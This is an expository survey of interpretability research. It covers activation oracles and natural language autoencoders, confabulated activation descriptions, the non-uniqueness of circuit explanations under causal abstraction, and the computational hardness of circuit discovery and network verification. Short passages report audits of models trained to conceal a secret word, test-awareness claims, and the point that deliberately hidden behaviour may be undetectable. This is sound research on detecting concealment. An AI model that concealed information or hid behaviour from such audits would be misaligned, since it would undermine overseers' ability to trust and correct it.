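The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. Unlike an NLA, an oracle therefore needs training examples with known answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models trained to conceal information. Some of these models hinted at a secret word without stating it. An oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that relied only on asking the model questions. But the oracles were often wrong, and their answers gave no indication of uncertainty.

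The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents its user as Russian can output "yes" from the question alone, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian has no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question could change scores by about 10%, and one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation of a model's answer about electronic locks.

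### Useful descriptions with false details

NLA descriptions also contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only a description, a judge model could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

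Some unsupported claims could still be true of the model, since it may infer things that the text doesn't mention. The invented names are plainly errors, but the description was still useful because it conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective allows incorrect descriptions, because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose a verbalizer mentioned King Jungjong whenever a passage concerned Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor would learn to turn the name into a typical Joseon activation, and the reconstruction error would fall, even if most of the passages never mentioned the king. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a closely related system built by Chalnev. Its descriptions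 identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess still has an expected error of 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation, and ruling out "up" helps with that task. In three models, the method kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

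Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported the problem and looked for ways to spot false claims. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to check individual claims. In their training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues saw it rise in all three of their runs.

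Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, substantially reduced false claims by having a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 training steps. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. All these checks and corrections apply to claims about the text, but an auditor cares most about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against the text.

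Editing a description gives some evidence about such claims. A system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired output, so the NLA had probably captured something that influenced the choice. But the experiment tested only one statement in a long description, in a setting where small changes to the prompt could alter the model's behaviour.

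### The reader's own knowledge

A reader model may also answer from what it already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined a forerunner of activation oracles on questions such as which currency a country uses. The reader was right 64% of the time with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, and the same model was right just as often with only the original text. The test therefore couldn't show that the reader had learned anything about the other model beyond the text that model was given.

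To separate what the two models knew, they trained the target on biographies that the reader had never seen, of invented people with invented attributes. The reader's accuracy was zero on every attribute. They then paired a reader that knew about such people with a target that didn't. The reader answered correctly 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the knowledge can't have come from the target.

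Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on their oracles, with attributes assigned at random so that a name gave no hint. The target saw only "My name is" and the person's name. Oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models, before those models learned about the invented people, so the improvement over guessing must come from the activations. The scores may be low partly because the targets encoded these facts weakly, since the targets did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about them.

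Another possibility is that a reader recovers the input text from the activation and reasons from that. Bazzani and Mossing found evidence that NLAs can do more. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given a few NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. Recovering the text can't by itself explain this. But training may have made the verbalizer better than Qwen at drawing such inferences, in which case the descriptions would contain conclusions that Qwen never reached.

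### How much a readout explains

These tools help most with the second grade of understanding, which is explaining one output. The "spider" readout and the swap that turned 8 into 6 together identify a step toward a particular answer. Without the swap, the readout would be only a hypothesis. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap.

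Predicting behaviour is a lower grade of understanding, but readouts don't automatically help with it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test of predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. NLAs and several other tools that read activations didn't improve on predictions made from the transcript alone.

A readout lists what an activation contains, so it mostly can't show the operations that produced those contents. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the Jacobian lens as a way to find a model's variables rather than its algorithm. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This reveals the order of the steps but not how the model adds or multiplies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise say that NLAs can't reveal the algorithms a model implements.

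Even a perfect reading of these words would leave out most of what the activations contain. The few lens directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. NLAs capture more, but each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would take five million. Some of what the lens misses affects the output. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break each line at about the right width, which requires keeping track of the line's length, yet no numbers appear in the lens as it writes. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the lines were.

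## Whether a mechanism has one correct explanation

When a tool shows the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appearing in turn inside a model, more than one algorithm may fit the observations. Researchers usually choose between the candidates by intervening. An algorithm passes if changing one of its steps has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network, but often several algorithms pass.

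### Matching interventions

The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to describe patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders in a common language. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is a change to the network, such as fixing an activation. The mapping τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the change to the network into a change to the algorithm. If we change the network, run it and translate the resulting state, we must get the same values as when we make the translated change to the algorithm and run it.

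Take two algorithms for adding three numbers:

s = a + b, then output s + c

t = b + c, then output a + t

The two algorithms always give the same output, but on the input (1, 2, 3) their intermediate values are s = 1 + 2 = 3 and t = 2 + 3 = 5. An interchange intervention, which is a form of patching, distinguishes them. If each algorithm runs on (1, 2, 3) with its intermediate value replaced by the one from (10, 20, 40), the first gives 30 + 3 = 33 and the second gives 1 + 60 = 61.

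Suppose one algorithm adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c, while a second computes b + c and then adds a. A network has two hidden neurons with activations a + b and c, and an output neuron that adds them. It runs on the input (1, 2, 3), with some hidden activations replaced by those from the input (10, 20, 40). Replacing the first activation gives 33, as the first algorithm predicts when its a + b is replaced. The second algorithm predicts 61 when its b + c is replaced, but no replacement in the network gives 61, since replacing the second activation gives 43 and replacing both gives 70. A more elaborate mapping between the second algorithm and the network wouldn't help, because the hidden layer keeps only the sum of a and b. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) therefore produce identical activations, but the second algorithm predicts 61 for one and 62 for the other.

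Suppose the network has three hidden neurons that hold a, b and c. If the first two neurons together stand for s, replacing their values gives 10 + 20 + 3 = 33. If the last two stand for t, replacing their values gives 1 + 20 + 40 = 61. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind, although the network adds all three numbers at once, without computing either partial sum.

Researchers score such tests by interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap.

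### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own and keeping those that got every answer right. For each circuit, they looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 such mappings, with at least one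 for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, as one would expect if a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

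The largest counts are partly due to a weak test. In one of the published circuits, one neuron can signal "the inputs are not both 1" and another "neither input is 1". A later neuron that receives both signals can be labelled "either signal is on" or just "the first signal is on". These labels disagree only when the second signal is on and the first is off, which no input can cause. Patching could create that combination by running the network on (1, 1) and replacing the second signal with its value from (0, 0). The later neuron's response would then be evidence against one of the labels. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they had already passed tests that used interventions.

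### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers have found pairs that perform the same task and share few connections. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on indirect object identification. For example, if John and Mary go shopping and John then hands someone a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers found one subgraph that performed the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched for another while penalising the use of connections from the first. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence.

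Chen and colleagues conclude that many distinct mechanisms support the task during normal operation, but their results leave room for doubt. Removing the first subgraph leaves 1,193 of the second one's connections in place, yet the remaining network picks the right name only 46% of the time, no better than guessing between the two. So the second subgraph does not simply take over. The few shared connections may matter a great deal, or other parts of the network may interfere. The test is also lenient, since a subgraph passes if it ranks two names correctly, even if its other predictions are nothing like GPT-2's.

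Circuits can also differ while computing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to produce D after A B C. They varied only how common the words were. Connections found for one frequency group usually helped with the others too, although the circuits for rare and common words looked specialised. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the search with words of the same frequency produced different circuits.

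Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this difference. Their negative result for word frequency is therefore some evidence against such a difference there, although the tests could have missed specialisation inside a component.

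Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a similar question about individual neurons. The study used questions that require an intermediate step. In one, a model must identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to reach the answer "Scar", the villain. Yavuz chose 12 neurons per question and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the hero, which usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group in three small models and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

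The neurons' effects roughly add up, which suggests a simpler explanation than two rival mechanisms. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 3.5 points and each of the 12 neurons shifts the balance by 1 point. Any four neurons will then change the answer. There are 495 such sets, many of them with no neurons in common, and they all work because four shifts of 1 point add up to more than 3.5.

### Any algorithm for any network

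The mappings so far have been simple, mostly assigning a group of neurons to each step. Many researchers allow more freedom, because a network may spread a variable across a whole layer. A common method converts the layer's activations h into a new list of numbers φ(h) and assigns some of those numbers to a step of the algorithm. It then swaps them for the values from another input and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. Gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Usually φ is linear and in effect just rotates the axes.

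Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output
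- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network performs the task correctly

The two-neuron adder fails the second condition, which is why one of its algorithms could be ruled out. When a layer does preserve the whole input, a sufficiently complicated φ can act like a large lookup table. It can recover the original inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return an activation that leads to that output. The match is then perfect, but φ performs most of the computation.

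Experiments by Sutter and colleagues, who used reversible neural networks for φ, show that gradient descent can find such mappings, at least for some algorithms. On the task of judging whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both matching or both differing), they reached more than 80% interchange-intervention accuracy with a network whose weights were still random. On indirect object identification, they reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task at all. Powerful probes raise the same problem.

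Flexible mappings also hid differences that linear ones had revealed. In the trained network for comparing pairs, linear mappings fitted the algorithm much less well at the third layer, a drop that seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. Non-linear mappings fitted almost perfectly at every layer. In Pythia-410M, a complicated mapping succeeded at every stage of training, while the linear fit improved roughly as the model learned the task.

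The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if a mapping between physical states and a program's states can be arbitrary, we learn almost nothing about an object by calling it a computer. Others replied that the mapping must be consistent with cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because its mappings do pass causal tests.

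### Restricting the mapping

An obvious response is to allow only linear mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained language model shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction is reasonable in practice. But it still assumes that networks store information linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence violate this assumption by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and fixes the mapping in advance, so that training cannot build the algorithm into the mapping.

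Either restriction rules out the lookup table but still allows more than one explanation. Both algorithms fit the three-neuron adder under a mapping that only groups neurons, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 mappings without learning a complicated φ.

### Predicting something new

Another response is to judge an explanation by how well it works on cases that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping for indirect object identification on names it had not been trained on, and its accuracy was low. A mapping that captured the model's method for tracking who gave what to whom should also work for new names, provided the model itself can handle them.

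In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly by checking whether the variables that cause its answers were present, or by reading the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both methods were more accurate than predictions based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. An explanation can therefore be useful beyond the data that produced it, even if it is not the only correct one.

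New interventions can also expose a bad explanation. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to help a model choose a country's capital. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result carried over to new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

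### Preferring the shorter explanation

The lookup table's length is a good objection to it as an explanation, provided we also count the length of the mapping between an explanation and the model. A two-line algorithm is not a short explanation if connecting it to the model takes an eight-layer neural network.

Simplicity is less useful for choosing between explanations of similar size. The two ways of adding three numbers are equally long, and in the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They also ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one extra node. The ranking also depends on which operations count as basic. If XOR is one of them, the shortest description of an XOR network is "XOR", which is true but doesn't explain how the network works. According to *Evaluating Explanations*,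 how to measure simplicity in interpretability is still an open question.

### Several explanations for different purposes

Interpretability researchers may not need a single explanation of a mechanism. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could likewise settle for explanations that let them predict and control a model's behaviour.

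Whether a mechanism has one correct explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that for controlling one fixed behaviour of one fixed system, any algorithm that passes the causal test is adequate, however strange its mapping to the system. People usually want more than this, such as to know how a model will respond to new inputs or change with further training. For that, the explanation's variables have to correspond to something the model uses when it generalises.

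### Recognising equivalent explanations

Some apparent disagreements are only differences in description. For instance, the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition may be two versions of one algorithm. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Since nobody can examine every such network, they estimate equivalence from samples, without having to say what algorithm either model uses. They make variants of each of the two models by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. Activations resemble each other if a linear formula can convert one set into the other. If the two models use the same algorithm, the model's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score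 near 1. The score is 0 if its own variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on transformers built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 models for each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were, averaging 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. For indirect object identification, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

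If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that scores as equivalent. But in the language model experiments, the variants were made by altering parts outside a circuit that others had already identified. If several circuits are equally valid, the score might depend on which one is used as the starting point. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high when compared with GPT-2 models, and the reason is unclear.

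### Uniqueness and prediction

The usual tests are not enough to show that researchers have found *the* algorithm a network uses. Researchers who claim this should at least specify the level of detail, the mappings they allowed between the algorithm and the network, and the interventions that ruled out alternatives. If the mappings are unrestricted, even a perfect score on the tests is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

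Several accounts can all predict a network's behaviour correctly, and complete understanding doesn't require there to be only one. Anyone who knows that the three-neuron adder returns a + b + c, and what happens when any of its neurons changes, understands it completely. No experiment could settle whether to write the sum as (a + b) + c or a + (b + c), because that is a choice about notation.

Rival explanations are a practical problem when they agree on every case tested so far but differ on others. For example, the bracket-closing transformer that Gao and colleagues studied could have been counting brackets, but only the averaging explanation implied the mistakes they later found in long lists. They could run that test because they had the right alternative in mind. For the XOR networks, researchers found the alternatives by exhaustive search, but a large model has far too many candidate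 explanations to list.

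## Computational hardness of finding explanations

Each component added to a network doubles the number of subsets that could be a circuit. A network with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. For some problems, a better method makes such a search unnecessary. A route planner, for instance, finds the shortest route between two cities without listing every route. Computational complexity theory studies which problems have such methods.

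### Easy and hard problems

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps takes 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes", such as a completed sudoku, in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

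An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if it is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that it can be solved in time polynomial in the input size, multiplied by a factor that depends only on some quantity k. This helps when k is small, as it may be in practice. With n = 1,000 neurons and k = 10, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰. Another option is an approximation algorithm, which guarantees an answer close to the best one, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest.

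### Checking a rule on every input

Before relying on a network, an engineer may want proof that its output stays below some limit for every input in a given range. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that for ReLU networks, deciding whether any input violates such a limit is NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on that input, but proving that no violation exists is hard, and this complementary problem is coNP-complete. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the hardness result to networks with just one hidden layer and one output.

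The difficulty comes from the kinks in the activation functions, which give n neurons up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Without nonlinear units there is only one pattern, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the check becomes a linear program. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows how a small network can encode a hard problem. The problem, 3SAT, is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold together, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three statements is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, four neurons are enough for the condition "x₁ or x₂ or x₃":

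(2/3)·[ReLU(x₁ − ½) + ReLU(x₂ − ½) + ReLU(x₃ − ½)] − ReLU((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 − 1/3)

If no statement is true, this gives 0. One true statement gives 1/3 − 0, two give 2/3 − 1/3, and three give 1 − 2/3, so a satisfied condition adds exactly 1/3. If a condition contains "not x₁", 1 − x₁ replaces x₁. A network for m conditions adds m such terms. Its output reaches m/3 if some assignment satisfies every condition, and otherwise stays at or below (m − 1)/3. Soltanalian proved that fractional inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher maximum output than inputs of 0 or 1. A fast way to decide whether the output ever exceeds (m − 1)/3 would therefore be a fast way to solve 3SAT, which is NP-complete.

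Verifying a network can take impractically long even when it has few inputs. A brute-force method checks the network's linear regions one by one, which takes roughly n^(Ld) steps for n neurons in L hidden layers and d inputs. With 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer and ten inputs, that is about 10³⁰ steps. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is essentially the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Even networks with a single input are hard to verify if the number of layers can grow.

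### Explaining a decision by its inputs

Many explanations of a single decision list the inputs that mattered. Suppose a network outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and it receives (1, 1, 0). Fixing the first two inputs guarantees the output whatever the third is, so together they are a sufficient reason. Changing either of them to 0 reverses the output, so each is a contrastive reason by itself.

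Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, found that the difficulty of finding the smallest reason of each kind depends on the type of model. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) summarise the results in *Unifying Formal Explanations*.

| Explanation | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-hard |
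| Smallest set of inputs whose change can reverse it | polynomial time | NP-hard |

Complexity theorists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP. For a neural network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is a verification problem, because it requires showing that no setting of the other inputs would change the decision. The table supports the common view that trees are easier to explain than networks, but even when a tree's prediction is easy to follow, its shortest explanation can be hard to find.

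In 2024, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and Katz extended this analysis from single decisions to a model's behaviour on all inputs. A global sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values always determine the output, so it can leave out only features that never affect the output. Bassan and colleagues point out that it often includes nearly every feature.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives the example of a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to determine the tree's predictions on 510 test inputs, but 15 were needed to determine them on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs. Simas could establish this without running the tree on every input because each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs with a single prediction. Comparing pairs of boxes shows whether removing a block would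 make two inputs with different predictions indistinguishable. This check can be far harder for models without such structure. For an arbitrary logic circuit, deciding whether even one input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

Global explanations can be easier to compute than explanations of single decisions. Bassan and colleagues looked for sets of input features that preserve a decision with at least a chosen probability, and from which no feature can be removed without falling below it. Finding such a set for a single decision is NP-hard even for decision trees, but finding one that meets the threshold on average over a fixed dataset takes polynomial time, even for neural networks.

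Fixing one more input can make an explanation worse, as the function "x₁ or x₂" shows. Suppose each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the network receives (1, 0) and outputs 1. With nothing fixed, a random input pair gives the same output with probability 0.75. Fixing x₂ at 0 lowers this to 0.5, so a search that adds or removes one input at a time can get stuck. Averaged over all four input pairs, however, fixing x₂ raises the probability from 0.625 to 0.75. On average, fixing more inputs never lowers the probability, so removing them one at a time works. For neural networks, the guarantee covers only the examples in the dataset.

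### Finding circuits

Sufficient and contrastive reasons don't describe a network's internal computation. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham questioned the belief that full access to a network's weights makes the network easy to reverse-engineer, and proved that finding small circuits is NP-hard. Their next paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), covers many of the questions researchers investigate with ablation and patching.

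The basic question concerns sufficient circuits. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that produces the network's output by itself, with all other neurons removed. The whole network always qualifies, so the question is whether a circuit of at most u neurons does. The hardness proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a social network contains k people who all know one another. For k = 3, the proof turns the social network into a neural network with four layers:

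- an input neuron, which receives 1
- a neuron for each person, which copies the input
- a neuron for each friendship, ReLU(p + q − 1), which is active only if the neurons for both friends are present
- an output neuron, which gives 1 if at least three friendship neurons are active and 0 otherwise

Suppose this network outputs 1. A sufficient circuit of at most eight neurons must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for at most three people. Three friendships among three people mean that they all know one another. If five people form a ring in which each knows only their two neighbours, any three friendships involve at least four people, so the smallest circuit has nine neurons.

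Finding three people who all know each other is easy, but the same construction works for groups of any size k. Finding such a group is the clique problem, which becomes intractable as k grows. A fast method for finding small circuits would solve the clique problem. The neural network in the construction has four layers for every k, so keeping networks shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

The table lists the main results. The last column applies to finding the smallest set of neurons instead of one below a given size.

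| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs | Can a fast method get close to the smallest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a small sufficient circuit? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | no |
| Can removing a few neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | no |
| Can fixing a few neurons at a set value change it? | NP-complete | NP-hard | no |
| Can patching a few neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard | no |
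| Is there a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard | no |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard | open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of examples but not to another? | polynomial time | open | does not apply |
| Which circuit is sufficient and has at least one neuron it can't do without? | polynomial time | open | does not apply |

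Here "no" means that, under standard conjectures, no fast method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest set, and some percentage margins are too small for any fast method to guarantee. It also means that no fast method is right with high probability. These results don't by themselves rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

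Counting the sufficient circuits, as Méloux and colleagues did for tiny networks, is also intractable in general. But some hard questions can be answered in practice when part of the problem is small. To find out whether an output stays the same no matter which neurons in a group of 20 are removed, a researcher can test all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. The search for one starts by listing the neurons in any order, to be removed one after another. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks the circuit. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit left just before that removal contains one neuron that is certainly essential to it, but may also contain many useless ones.

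Existing heuristics that remove components step by step run in polynomial time, so they can't be expected to find the smallest circuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues think these heuristics tend to find quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts, or match the network on the test prompts but fail on others.

### From worst cases to trained networks

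These theorems limit methods that must succeed on every network, and don't imply that any particular network is hard to explain. The neurons of the modular addition network have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, yet researchers worked out most of its algorithm because training had produced a regular pattern they could recognise.

The networks in the proofs were constructed to encode arbitrary social networks and lists of conditions, not trained. Soltanalian examined whether they are hard only because of exact coincidences among their weights, which training would never produce. Even with random noise of standard deviation about 0.0005 added to every weight and bias, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems quickly. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on such coincidences. But a trained network may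 differ from all of these networks by much more than a little noise, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far is against this, since heuristics for finding circuits often give inconsistent or unfaithful results. This evidence is indirect, because heuristics may also disagree when a network contains several valid circuits. Having several should make it easier to find one, but harder to decide which one explains the network.

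Programs called SAT solvers can solve many large, real-world instances of NP-complete problems like 3SAT. Most of the questions about circuits for given inputs are also NP-complete, so researchers could translate them into a form that these solvers accept. Questions about circuits that must be sufficient on every input belong to a harder class, for which this translation is not available.

The theorems also use a stricter standard than most researchers do. A sufficient circuit must reproduce the output exactly, whereas researchers often accept one that preserves most of a behaviour. The results on approximation concern the circuit's size, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work. A useful circuit also does not have to be the smallest, since a circuit of 110 neurons is almost as informative as one of 100. In another respect, the theorems understate the difficulty,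 because even the smallest circuit is only a list of neurons that someone still has to interpret.

The computational limits on finding explanations apply to any method, whether people or AI systems carry it out. A capable AI system might still recognise patterns in trained networks that people miss. But cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, no person or AI system can efficiently find some kinds of deliberately hidden behaviour.

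### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification programs to find circuits in small image networks. A common method removes components one at a time and checks on sample images that the output has not changed much. Hadad and colleagues instead joined the network and the candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the two outputs stayed close for every image in a small region around each sample.

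The table compares the two methods on four networks. The components are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the other three. These filters detect small visual patterns.

| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, sampling | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Circuit size, proof | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
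| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits failed on images almost identical to the ones used to find them. All the circuits from the second method held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues also proved guarantees for patching, in which the components outside the circuit can take any values they would have on images in the region. Only 33 to 63% of circuits found with ordinary ablation passed that test.

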